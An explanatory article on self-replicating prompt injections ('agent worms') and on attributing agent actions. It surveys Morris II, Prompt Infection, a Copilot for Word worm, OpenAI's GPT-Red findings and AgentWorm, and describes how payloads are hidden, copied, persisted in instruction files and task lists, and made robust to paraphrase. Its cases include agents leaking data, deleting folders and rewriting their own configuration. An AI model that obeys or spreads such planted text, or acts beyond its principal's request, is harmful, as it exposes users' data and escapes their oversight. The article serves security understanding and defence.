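# Worms and viruses that spread between AI agents, and the problem of attributing what agents do

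## What is an AI agent worm, and what does it mean to attribute an agent's action?

An AI agent worm is text that copies itself from one AI agent to another. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and send messages, change files or run programs on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages, shared documents and messages from other agents. If one of these texts contains instructions that include passing the text on, and the agent follows them, the next agent to read its output receives the same instructions. The text can keep spreading this way without any further action by its author.

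Attribution means establishing which agent did something, which instruction caused the act, and which principal was behind it. Worms make this harder because the agent that does the damage usually belongs to a victim, and the instruction may have passed through a dozen other victims first.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot send an email on its own. Agent software makes this possible by giving the model a list of tools, each with a name and a short description, and checking the model's output for a request to use one. When it finds a request, the software runs the tool, passes the result back to the model, and checks the next output.

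1. The model reads all the text it has before it, which is called its context: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a record of the steps so far.
2. It decides what to do next by writing text. This may be an answer to the user, or a request in a fixed format, such as the name of the email tool followed by a recipient and a message.
3. The software carries out the request.
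4. The software adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole of it again.

The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a tool request. Clearing an inbox might take dozens of rounds, and the user may not look at any of them.

Tool results create the risk because they are often text that a stranger wrote, and they join the same sequence as the user's request. Agent software marks where each part came from, but the markers are also just text. Training teaches the model to give them weight, but nothing prevents it from acting on a sentence in the wrong part. Ordinary programs can also confuse data with commands, but a programmer can usually keep the two separate, for instance by keeping a database query apart from the customer's name that goes into it. This is much harder with a language model because people want it to follow instructions that it finds in what it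 reads, as when a user tells an agent to work through the to-do list in a document.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) classes it as a form of social engineering, like phishing emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. The company trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and runs automated monitors to catch attacks, but it still describes the problem as hard and unsolved. In November 2025, it said it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant scale.

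### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write to that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

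Every component worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the system that licensed it, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy rejects the obvious patches. The compiler cannot refuse to write to the system directory, because somebody may have a legitimate reason to send output there, and a special rule for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. He proposes using capabilities instead. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. To send output to the billing file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which he did not have.

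An agent with an inbox can end up in the compiler's position. Suppose Ana, who runs a small firm, tells her agent to answer the emails that arrived overnight. The agent can read her inbox, search her files and send mail. One email looks like a question about an invoice, but below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to find the latest bank statement and send it to a certain address. When the agent calls the inbox tool, the instruction enters its context. On the next round the model writes a request to search the files for bank statements, and on the round after that a request to send one. The software carries out both. Every permission check passes because Ana gave her agent access to her files and mailbox.

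Ana's agent is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that a stranger has tricked into using that authority for him. Its action is harder to attribute than the compiler's. The compiler received the file name in a fixed slot in the command, so an engineer could tell exactly which words came from the user. The agent receives Ana's request and the stranger's sentence in a single stream, and its request to send the bank statement doesn't show which one prompted it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a software security vendor, predicts that networks of agents will greatly increase the number of confused deputies and recommends Hardy's capabilities as the solution.

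### Viruses and worms

So far, the email harms only Ana. The injected text, including any harmful instructions, is the payload. If it also includes an instruction to paste the whole passage at the foot of every reply, it becomes a self-replicating prompt, and Ana's replies become carriers. If a customer's agent reads one of those replies and obeys, the payload has made a hop. A payload that keeps making hops without further help from its author is an agent worm. Researchers built one that spread among email assistants in 2024.

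The older meaning of "worm" fits this only in part. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a worm as a program that can run independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus, in his definition, is code that adds itself to other programs and cannot run until somebody runs the host program. A self-replicating prompt has something of each. It does nothing until a model reads it, much as a virus waits for its host. But it also travels across a network from machine to machine, and no person has to decide to pass it on. Spafford wanted people to choose the name by how a program propagates, since intent and damage are often matters of dispute, and by that rule "worm" is the better word. (Usage was never tidy. Newspapers called the program he was writing about a virus, and so did two of the people who took it apart.)

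### The Morris worm of 1988

Spafford wrote about the worm that struck the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the network had some 60,000 computers. It could infect Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running versions of Berkeley UNIX. Staff at Stanford found it by nine in the evening, US Eastern time. It reached Berkeley an hour later, and soon after midnight Princeton's main machine crashed under the load.

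Each copy of the worm collected the names of other computers from the machine it was on and tried several ways into them. It used a debugging option in the mail program sendmail that let a message carry commands in place of the recipient's address. It also exploited a flaw in finger, a service for looking up users, by sending 536 bytes of input to a space that held 512. The excess overwrote part of the program's memory, and on a VAX the machine then ran the worm's instructions. The worm guessed passwords by trying users' names, the same names backwards, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the system's dictionary. Some machines accepted logins from certain others without a password, and the worm used this to enter as what looked like an authorised user. Once inside, it ran a 99-line starter program, which connected back to the copy that had sent it and fetched the rest of the worm.

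The sendmail and finger attacks were the same kind of attack as prompt injection, in that a program took in outside data and ended up treating it as commands. Programmers at Berkeley published fixes for both flaws within two days, and a patched machine was safe from those two attacks however the next worm worded them. Agents have no fix of this kind for prompt injection.

The worm overloaded computers by running too many copies of itself. A new copy was supposed to look for others on the same machine so that one of them could quit, but one copy in seven skipped the check and became, in Spafford's word, "immortal". At the University of Utah, the load on a gateway machine rose to 100, when a load under 10 was normal for that hour. The worm destroyed nothing. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) repeats one analyst's list of things it did not do, including deleting files, altering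 files and sending out the passwords it had cracked. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves and so missed the fixes that others were posting on it. Most computers were clean within 48 to 72 hours.

The worm's author was hard to identify. The worm deleted its files from disk, encrypted the copies it held in memory and kept changing its process number. Spafford's chronology has it running on a Cornell machine at about five o'clock and on an MIT machine, where anonymous outsiders could leave files, at about six. He could not say which was the real release. The code also contained a routine meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after roughly every fifteenth infection, but a mistake kept it from sending anything. Spafford thought the routine might have been a feint to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley.

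The name of the worm's author came from people who knew it. Early on 3 November 1988, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom the author had telephoned, sent an anonymous message to a mailing list with advice on stopping the worm. Two days later Markoff (1988), in *Author of Computer 'Virus' Is Son Of N.S.A. Expert on Data Security*, named Robert T. Morris Jr., a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, citing three sources. The Pentagon had heard that the story was coming, but in a note of 4 November the Office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense (1988) told the Secretary that the author's identity had not been confirmed.

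Cornell found a list of passwords in Morris's computer account that closely resembled the worm's list. But Stuart Lynn, the university's vice president for information technologies, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it was unclear whether Morris had been the one using the account. A Cornell commission led by Lynn spent the winter investigating, using the account's files, telephone records, and interviews at Cornell and Harvard. Morris declined to speak to the commission. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that the commission found Morris had created and spread the worm alone. A federal court later convicted him, and the outcome of his appeal to the Second Circuit, *United States v. Morris* (1991), depended on what the government had to prove he intended.

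### Five questions of attribution

Lynn cautioned that identifying an account may not identify the person behind it. With an agent, there is more between the account and the person, so it helps to split attribution into five questions. Ana's poisoned email shows what an answer to each might look like.

1. Which account or machine? The bank statement left from Ana's mailbox, and the mail server's log will show it. This is the easiest of the five to answer, and on its own it points at the victim.
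2. Which model? The agent software sent its context to a particular version of a particular company's language model. The outgoing email does not show which. Ana's settings might, or the company's usage records. The answer matters because one version may fall for a payload that the next one ignores, and some agent software switches between models in the middle of a task.
3. Which run of the agent? Ana's agent may start afresh every morning, or have several sessions going at once, all with the same account and the same model. Only a run that read the poisoned email had the payload in its context, and picking it out takes a log that ties each tool call to a session. In 1988 this question hardly came up, since all the copies followed the same code.
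4. Which instruction? There are two candidates, Ana's request and the stranger's sentence. If the software kept the full context, an investigator can read both and make a good guess. She can also test the guess by running the agent again without the sentence to see whether the leak stops. She has to do this many times, because a model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions. Asking the agent for its reasons is weaker evidence, since the explanation is newly generated text and need not match what produced the act.
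5. Which principal? Ana is the agent's principal. She gave it access to her mail and files, and she did not want this done with them. The stranger wrote the instruction but is not the agent's principal, and all Ana has of him is a sender's address, which may be false. If the email was itself one hop of a worm, the address belongs to another victim, and the investigator has to begin again at that person's mailbox.

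The first four answers depend on records that somebody chose to keep before anything went wrong. The case against Morris drew on both records and people he had talked to. Someone who writes a payload may also have told friends about it, but there are no such witnesses to what happened inside an agent's run.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about agent worms comes from laboratory experiments, demonstrations on commercial products and real incidents. These three kinds of evidence can support conclusions of different strength.

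In a laboratory experiment, researchers set up their own agents, plant a payload and record what happens. They can repeat the trial and change one thing at a time, so a good experiment can establish that a payload spreads under stated conditions, how often, and why. It is much weaker evidence of how often the payload would spread elsewhere. The researchers chose the model, the tools, the permissions and which agents write to which, and any of those choices may have made spreading easier or harder than in an actual office. The results also go out of date quickly, because companies replace their models every few months.

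A demonstration on a commercial product removes part of that doubt, because the attack worked on software that customers were using, with whatever defences the vendor had in place at the time. But a demonstration is typically one success after an unknown number of failures, so we can't tell from it how often the attack works, and the vendor has often fixed the flaw before the public hears of it. The victim is usually the researcher's own test account, so it remains unclear whether any criminal would find the attack worth the effort.

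Only real incidents can show that somebody released a worm on people who had not agreed to it, and what harm it did them, but the records of these incidents can be imprecise. Markoff estimated that the 1988 Morris worm infected as many as 6,000 computers, a tenth of the Internet, while Spafford put it at under 5 per cent, which would be fewer than 3,000. These estimates differ by a factor of two even though several teams had taken the worm's code apart line by line. Incidents can also go unnoticed. People noticed the Morris worm partly because a design error filled their machines with copies of it, and a version that left one quiet copy on each computer might have run for much longer before anyone looked for it. A shortage of reported agent worms is therefore only weak evidence that there have been few of them.

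## How does an instruction copy itself from one agent to the next?

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described the first agent worm, a self-replicating prompt that could pass from one email assistant to another. The researchers called it Morris II, after the worm of 1988, because students at Cornell had written both. The paper came out in March 2024, when companies were building language models into their email programs. To avoid releasing a live worm, the researchers ran it only in virtual machines on their own laptops, against an assistant they had written themselves. They also reported it to OpenAI and Google, whose models were vulnerable to it.

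### Through the inbox

Morris II exploits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which an email assistant uses to take earlier correspondence into account. A language model keeps nothing from one query to the next, so the assistant stores every email its user sends or receives in a database. When a new email arrives, the assistant finds the stored emails most similar to it and puts them in the model's context along with the new one. One person's email can therefore affect a reply to somebody else.

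Suppose Ana's firm uses an assistant like this, and it sends replies without asking her.

1. The attacker sends Ana an email that opens with a vague request for a meeting and continues with a self-replicating prompt.
2. Ana's assistant answers the email and stores it in the database. The infection can now sit there for days without any effect.
3. Ben, a customer, writes to Ana about something else.
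4. The assistant searches the database for emails that resemble Ben's, and the attacker's email is among the results.
5. The model reads all of this and obeys the prompt. Its reply to Ben starts with a copy of the prompt, goes on to answer his question, and ends with email addresses and phone numbers from Ana's other correspondence.
6. The assistant sends the reply. Ben's assistant stores it, and the next person who writes to Ben may get a copy too.

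The stolen details go to Ben. To get any himself, the attacker would have to write to an infected assistant and hope its reply contained some.

Cohen and colleagues call Morris II a "zero-click" worm because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. The term is slightly too strong because, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the application must still index, retrieve and process the email automatically. If Ana's assistant showed her its drafts, she would have a good chance of noticing a block of strange instructions at the top of a letter to a customer.

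### The definition

Let G be the model and x a piece of text, so that G(x) is what the model writes after reading x. In the simplest case, x is a self-replicating prompt if

G(x) → x

The model reads the text and writes it out again. In a mailbox, though, the prompt never arrives alone, so Cohen and colleagues give a second form, which in slightly different notation is

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → h ‖ x

The sign ‖ joins texts end to end. The texts before and after the prompt x in the context, such as Ana's other emails, are w and y, and h is the harmful output, such as her list of contacts. Cohen and colleagues use "payload" for h alone. The attacker can't know what will be in the next victim's context, so the model has to reproduce all of x for many different values of w and y. The harmful output can change at every hop, since the same prompt will extract different contacts from Ben's mailbox than from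 Ana's.

Any capable language model can repeat a passage when asked, so the difficulty is getting it to follow that request when it comes from a stranger's email. Cohen and colleagues used a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to set aside its usual rules, and they point out that people share jailbreaks freely on public forums. They compare the resulting self-replicating prompt to a buffer overflow, the kind of attack that the 1988 worm used against finger. The prompt makes the model produce another instruction, instead of the data that an ordinary prompt produces.

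### How often Morris II made a hop

The test used 50 real emails from one author's academic account, the last 25 he had received and the last 25 he had sent. The team treated each received email in turn as new, put the other 49 in the database with the worm's email, and had a model write a reply. They did this with ten context sizes, from 5 to 50 retrieved emails, for a total of 250 combinations. They counted the prompt as copied only if the reply reproduced it letter for letter, and counted data as stolen if the reply contained at least one genuine address or phone number.

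These are the results for Google's Gemini Pro:

| Emails retrieved for each reply | Chance that the worm's email was among them | Chance that Gemini then copied the prompt and leaked data | Resulting hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | one per 10–20 emails received |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | one per 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about one per 10 |

Retrieving more emails made the worm's email more likely to reach the model but made Gemini less likely to follow its instructions, so the worm worked best with medium-sized contexts. In the largest contexts, Gemini also invented 10 to 50 per cent of the addresses it listed.

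The other model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the worm's instruction every time when its context held 5 or 10 emails. For larger contexts, the paper gives two overlapping sets of figures that disagree. In one, the worm spreads once for every 2 to 5 emails received when the context holds 15 to 50 emails. In the other, it spreads once for every 5 to 20 emails received when the context holds 35 to 50. The position of the worm's email in the context did not affect GPT-4, but it had a large effect on Gemini when the context held 30 or more emails.

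These rates depend heavily on the size of the mailbox. The database held only 50 emails, so a random choice of five would have included the worm's email 10 per cent of the time, and a random choice of 50 would always have included it. The assistant's search therefore found the worm's email no more often than chance would have. In a mailbox with thousands of messages, the search might rarely retrieve a vague note about a meeting unless the attacker wrote it to resemble the victim's usual mail. Each of the 250 combinations also covered only one hop, from the original email to one reply.

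The researchers later repeated the work with 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five of the messages that assistants generated compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. That rate is high, but it comes from a controlled test with small mailboxes, averaging 100 emails each.

### A picture that gets itself forwarded

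Cohen and colleagues also built a version for assistants that sort mail. Their test program used a model to classify each email as spam, as needing a reply or as something that might interest other people. In the last case, the program also used the model to pick which of the user's contacts would want to see the email, and forwarded it to them. An attacker who can make the model output "forward" has a worm, because the program then sends the email on with the attack still inside.

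The researchers hid the instruction in a picture meant for LLaVA, an open-source model that reads images as well as text. Starting with a genuine advertisement from the drone maker DJI, they calculated how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's next word, adjusted the pixels to make the word they wanted more likely, and repeated this until LLaVA gave the whole intended answer. The changes were too small for a person to notice, but LLaVA, which had classified the original advertisement as spam, classified the altered one as something to forward.

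In this version, the arrival of the email sets off the forwarding, so the worm does not have to wait for someone else to write to the victim. LLaVA can only write text, so the mail program copies the picture, using a forwarding feature that its users want.

However, the attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the changes. Without one, he has to hope that a picture made for a different model will work. Long instructions are also harder to hide. In 70 trials with ten pictures, the success rate fell as the hidden text grew from one token (a word or part of a word) to 64.

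### Between agents that work together

Some companies split a job among several agents that send each other their results. Often only one of these agents reads web pages or email. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether an instruction injected through that agent could reach the others, which never read outside text directly.

The prompt has four parts. The first tells the agent to disregard its original instructions. The second assigns tasks according to each agent's role and tools. The third is a shared note that agents add information to as the prompt passes through them. The fourth tells each agent to pass on the whole prompt.

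Lee and Tiwari show how a self-copying prompt could steal data. A user asks an ordinary question, and an agent that reads the web opens a page containing the malicious prompt and repeats the prompt in its output. The next agent, which manages a database, copies internal records into a shared note and passes the prompt along. A third agent writes a program that sends the note to the attacker. The theft requires all three agents because the web reader can't open the database and the database agent can't send anything out. For scams and malicious links, the prompt includes an instruction for the last agent to leave the prompt out of its output, so the user sees the harmful answer without the instructions behind it.

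To find out how much the copying mattered, Lee and Tiwari compared this prompt with one that did not replicate. The non-replicating prompt told the first agent to say "perform A". The second agent receives that instruction and performs A, but has no instruction to pass to the third. An attacker could wrap the instruction in more layers, but each agent would remove one, so the attacker would have to know in advance how many agents there were. A self-replicating prompt avoids this problem because it reaches every agent in the same form.

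The researchers tested a self-replicating prompt and a non-replicating one on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 360 pairs of user requests and attacks to test scams, malicious links and manipulated content, and a separate set-up to test data theft. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, the non-replicating prompt struggled to compromise more than two agents. The self-replicating prompt spread further, but it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than when all the agents shared a complete message history, because the chain broke if any one agent failed to copy it.

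When agents shared a history, copying mattered less because later agents could read the original injection. The self-replicating prompt still did better in most cases. Its success rate was 13.92 per cent higher with GPT-4o and 209 per cent higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But for data theft by larger groups of agents, the non-replicating prompt did better by 8.48 per cent on average. Lee and Tiwari think this is because copying gave each agent another step to get wrong in an already complicated task.

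Attacks failed more often against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo than against GPT-4o, partly because the older model was less competent and garbled the prompt or did nothing. GPT-4o more often recognised an attack and ignored it. Lee and Tiwari report that GPT-4o ignored 66 per cent of the self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9 per cent. These are probably shares of the failed attacks, since they come from a breakdown of why attacks failed. When an attack on GPT-4o succeeded, the model carried out the instructions more accurately. A better model may therefore catch more injections but also spread the ones it misses more effectively.

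### Self-copying text in commercial products

Researchers have since found the same mechanism in software that people use at work. Late in 2025, the security company Radware showed that hidden text in an email could take over ChatGPT if the user had connected it to an inbox, and could then use the inbox to spread. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December without explaining how, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Another demonstration, AgentHopper, spread between coding assistants through git repositories, the shared stores where programmers keep their code and its history. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 attacks on language-model software, classes three of them as AI worms.

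The Word worm of 2026 is the clearest case of copying in a product. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, could carry hidden instructions from document to document. Joos (2026) explains in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that the attacker types the instructions in tiny white letters on a white page. Copilot removes colour and font size before it processes the text, so the model receives the hidden sentences as ordinary text.

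The worm spreads when someone asks Copilot to draft a new document using the infected one as a source. Copilot may mistake the hidden sentences for part of the user's request, change the draft as instructed, and copy the sentences into it. The new document then works as a carrier even without the attacker's original, according to Måløy's description, quoted in Willison (2026). Joos gives the example of a poisoned market analysis from the internet that distorts a company's financial report, which then infects later reports.

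A document infected with this worm does nothing until someone picks it as source material, so the worm is closer to a virus in the older sense. It can spread only as fast as people in an office reuse files, but nobody finds it odd when a colleague sends last quarter's report as a template.

Måløy told Microsoft about the flaw in early March 2026, and the company confirmed it on 31 March. Microsoft tried to fix it with a patch and then an upgrade of the model, but the worm survived both, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Måløy published his findings at the end of July but withheld the wording of the instructions. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self propagating worm like attack* describes the 144 days before publication as coordinated disclosure, the practice of giving a vendor time to fix a flaw before it is made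 public. There was still no fix when Joos wrote about the worm on 1 August.

Copilot is supposed to copy useful text from source documents into new drafts, so Microsoft has to stop it from copying self-replicating instructions without also blocking the text a draft needs.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the company's discovery to 27 June. The discovery came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *Unlocking self improvement GPT Red* describes as a model that attacks other GPT models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI gave attack models of this type the extra goal of making the victim repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. The idea of a worm therefore came from OpenAI, but the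 models found wording that worked without a human writing it for them.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press, gives details of three cases.

In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session for Thursday at five. The email contains a hidden request to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, supposedly to help the scheduling system. The assistant does both, so its reply also contains the hidden request.

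In another case, a user asked a model to make an Excel workbook from a set of data and told it not to ask questions. The data included a fake system warning that tricked the model into deleting a folder of reports and then copying the whole attack into a file. That file could infect the next agent to open it.

The third case took place in Slack, a workplace chat program. The injection led the agent through a series of messages that each seemed relevant to its task but drew it a little further from the user's request. The agent eventually sent messages to people the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection. OpenAI calls this attack "multi-hop", but the hops are a single agent's steps from message to message, not transfers between agents.

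In the email and file cases, the victims were research versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the attacker was based on the same model. In the Slack case, the victim and the attacker were both GPT-5.5, a stronger model already on sale, and the attacker ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

OpenAI said it had seen no sign of these attacks in real incidents, or anywhere outside its training and testing environments, where the emails and deleted files are simulated. Cross also points out that each published example stops after one agent has copied the injection. The examples show that recent models will write the copy, but not how often a second agent would obey it.

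### One email, three recipients

To see what a chain would require, suppose the trainer's email goes to Carla, and that everyone she deals with also uses an agent.

Carla's agent has two relevant texts in its context: her request to book Thursday at five and the email with the hidden passage. It writes a reply in Spanish accepting the time and quotes the full email underneath. Carla may never look at the reply.

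The reply goes to Dev, the trainer, whose agent has instructions to enter bookings and find a room. The agent reads those instructions, Carla's acceptance and the quoted email. The hidden passage now comes from a client's address, which may make it look more trustworthy than before. Dev's agent adds Elif, the gym's manager, to the conversation, asks her in Spanish for a room on Thursday, and quotes Carla's message with everything beneath it.

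Elif's agent sees her standing instruction to deal with room requests, then Dev's request, then two layers of older mail with the passage at the bottom. It replies to Dev and Carla in Spanish that the room is free, and quotes the whole thread. The passage is now back where it started. It will reach someone new only if one of the agents adds another person to the conversation, so a real attacker would probably tell the agent to include the text in every email it sends.

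The chain can break at any of the three agents. An agent may recognise the passage as an injection, or cut old mail from its context before the model reads it. One of the people may also notice that everybody has suddenly started writing in Spanish. If each agent had an even chance of obeying, independently of the others, all three would obey in one case out of eight.

Even an agent that ignores the instruction may pass it on. Many mail programs automatically quote the previous message, so Dev's agent could write to Elif in plain English, ignore the hidden passage, and still deliver it to her agent.

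## How does an infection survive after the conversation ends?

When the session in which Carla's agent read the trainer's hidden passage ends, the software discards its context. The next session starts from the developer's standing instructions and Carla's new request, so the passage has no further effect unless the agent opens the email again. A worm that exists only in the context has to spread to another agent before the session ends.

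Morris II could persist between sessions in the assistant's email database, but a search then had to retrieve it. Personal agents keep text in places they read much more reliably. To learn its owner's habits, an agent has to write notes about them and reread those notes later, along with any payload that has gotten into them.

Some of the notes are persistent instruction files, which the agent reads at the start of every session to learn how to behave. Others are memory entries, such as the name of Carla's dentist. Many agents also have a schedule that wakes them at set times to check a list of pending tasks. If a payload is in that list, the agent can carry it out while Carla is asleep, even if nobody has sent the agent anything.

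Stored payloads are harder to clean up and to trace. Carla could delete the email and still have the payload in her agent's memory. Switching to another model would not help, because the new model would read the same files, and a restored backup can bring the infection back, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes poisoned memory as difficult to attribute once the original injection has disappeared. An investigator who opens the memory file may find only a sentence written by the agent itself, with no sender's name, and the agent may have read the stranger's message weeks earlier.

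### What OpenClaw reads when it starts

Zhang, Wei and colleagues built a worm that lives in an instruction file and published it in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, since renamed AgentWorm. It infects OpenClaw, open-source software released in the winter of 2025–26 for running a personal agent on one's own computer. The owner talks to the agent through apps such as Telegram, Discord or WhatsApp, and the agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. Zhang and colleagues put the number of active OpenClaw copies at over 40,000. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of over 220,000.

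OpenClaw stores what an agent knows about itself and its owner in ordinary text files:

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including what to do at start-up and in group chats |
| SOUL.md | The agent's personality and the limits on its behaviour |
| USER.md | A profile of the owner |
| MEMORY.md | Facts and preferences the agent has learned |
| Skill files | Instructions and scripts for extra abilities, which owners can download from a public marketplace called ClawHub |

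The agent can edit these files itself, because that is how it adapts to its owner. According to *ASTELD* (2026), other text files on the same machine hold the owner's passwords and access keys unencrypted.

AGENTS.md is the most useful of these files to a worm. One section lists steps for the agent to carry out at the start of every session. In the release that Zhang and colleagues tested, that section ended with "Don't ask permission. Just do it." Another section tells the agent when to speak up in a group chat. OpenClaw passes the file to the model as part of its standing instructions, and nothing in the file shows whether a line came from the owner or from a message the agent read earlier.

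### How AgentWorm works

The payload has three parts: the harmful act, an instruction to install the payload in the agent's own AGENTS.md, and an instruction to pass the payload on to other agents.

The infection is installed in two places, which Zhang and colleagues call anchors. The first, a copy in the start-up section, makes the agent carry out the harmful act each time a session begins. But a session can last a long time, and the agent reads its start-up steps only at the beginning. The second anchor is therefore a new rule in the group-chat section that tells the agent to respond when somebody joins.

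Suppose Carla's agent is infected and shares a group chat with several others.

1. Dev's agent joins the chat.
2. The group-chat rule prompts Carla's agent to post the payload, worded as a routine update that everyone in the group should adopt.
3. Dev's agent concludes that the update is legitimate and edits its own AGENTS.md in both places.
4. The next time Dev's agent starts, it carries out the harmful act.
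5. When someone joins another chat that Dev's agent is in, it posts the payload there.

The payload is a request for something agents do all the time, written in the tone of a colleague with the authority to ask. It contains no jailbreak of the kind Morris II needed.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to infect the next agent. In the example, Carla's agent reads its own file and copies the steps into the chat, then asks Dev's agent to post the edited version back so that Carla's agent can check the wording. Carla's agent could instead post a link to a web page with ready-made start-up steps. Or it could recommend a skill that the attacker has published on ClawHub. The skill's setup instructions include adding the payload to AGENTS.md.

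The harmful acts in the tests were collecting details about the host computer, wasting its processing power, and fetching new instructions from a web address. With the third, an attacker can change what every infected agent does by editing one page, without reinfecting any of them.

### How often it worked

The March version reports 180 trials, 20 for each combination of route and harmful act. All used OpenClaw 2026.3.13 and the model Minimax M2.5. The agents ran on a single computer and talked through a simulated group chat. The researchers infected the first agent by hand. A trial counted as a success if the victim changed its AGENTS.md, carried out the harmful act after a restart, and sent the payload on when a newcomer joined.

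By that measure, AgentWorm succeeded in 85 per cent of trials. The researchers later extended the test to five models, and the rate fell to 63 per cent. They give a breakdown by route for four of the five:

| Route | March 2026, one model | Later version, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 80% | 54% |
| Skill from ClawHub | 95% | 81% |
| Direct message | 80% | 59% |
| All routes | 85% | 65% |

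The skill route worked best in both versions, probably because an agent installing something expects to follow setup instructions. The March attacks failed at the first step in only 14 of the 180 trials. In most of those, the agent declined to change its configuration and mentioned caution. In all of the other 166, the agent edited its configuration file and later passed on the payload.

That last figure is less alarming than it looks because it counts payloads sent, not newcomers infected. The researchers checked whether the agent's message to the newcomer contained the payload, and they accepted messages that only expressed the same idea. They also describe the infection as starting from a single message, but each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to four turns each. A real attacker might get the same chances in a chat that nobody is watching.

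In each of three trials, the researchers restarted an infected agent five times. The payload was still in the file after all 15 restarts, and the agent carried out the harmful act after 12 of them.

### What paraphrase does to a payload

A direct message has to pass through the model, which may reword it. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran five chains of direct messages, each up to five hops long, with a payload that collects details about the host. The payload infected the next agent in 20 of 22 attempts, including all ten at the first two hops. Three chains reached the five-hop limit.

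The payload's wording weakened as it spread. Early copies were close to word for word and presented the change as a directive from a coordinator. From the third hop on, an agent might describe it as a suggestion from a peer, summarise the steps, or leave out the part about editing the file. Two failures in 12 are too few to show how quickly a longer chain would die out, but it makes sense that weaker wording would make copies more likely to fail, since the payload depends on sounding official.

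The web and skill routes avoid this problem because the infected agent only has to reproduce a link or the name of a skill, and the next agent fetches the full text unchanged. But the worm then depends on a page or package that somebody can take down.

An attacker could also write a payload that survives rewording. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used three language models to search for such payloads automatically. The first writes candidate payloads, the second summarises and paraphrases them as a busy agent might, and the third judges whether the result would still make an agent save the text, spread it and carry out the attack. The selected payloads kept more of their meaning after rewording than ordinary ones did, but Zha and Wang report only the general trend, partly to avoid helping attackers.

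### Searching three platforms for hiding places

AgentWorm was built by people who had studied one product and knew which file to target. Zha and Wang tested whether a program could find such files in software it had no prior information about. They used three open-source agent platforms that keep files between sessions, load them into the model's context and connect to messaging apps. They call the platforms A, B and C, and are withholding the names while the developers work on fixes.

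Their program reads a platform's source code and maps how data moves through the software. It looks for paths that begin where the software reads a file and end where it assembles the model's context. An infection could persist in a file on such a path if the agent can also write to that file. The program then ranks these files, mainly by where their text appears in the context. It found 11 such files on platform A, 12 on B and 8 on C.

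Zha and Wang's attack uses the lists of pending tasks that agents check on a schedule, a check some platforms call a heartbeat. A stranger's message gets the agent to write the payload into its list. At the next heartbeat, the software puts the list in front of the model, and the model posts a message to a shared channel, where other agents read it and do the same. The worm made three hops on each platform, and three more in a chain that crossed from one platform to another, without any human action after the first message. Zha and Wang say the worm could infect a whole network of agents within minutes if the heartbeats are frequent, but they give no measured times.

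### Where a file enters the context

Agent software usually divides the context into a system prompt for standing instructions and a user prompt for the current request. Of the 31 files that Zha and Wang found, 5 went into the system prompt and 26 into the user prompt. On all three platforms, models followed payloads in the user prompt substantially more often than those in the system prompt. Zha and Wang conclude that a file's position determines whether an attacker can exploit it, and that a task list is therefore more dangerous than a file describing the agent's identity.

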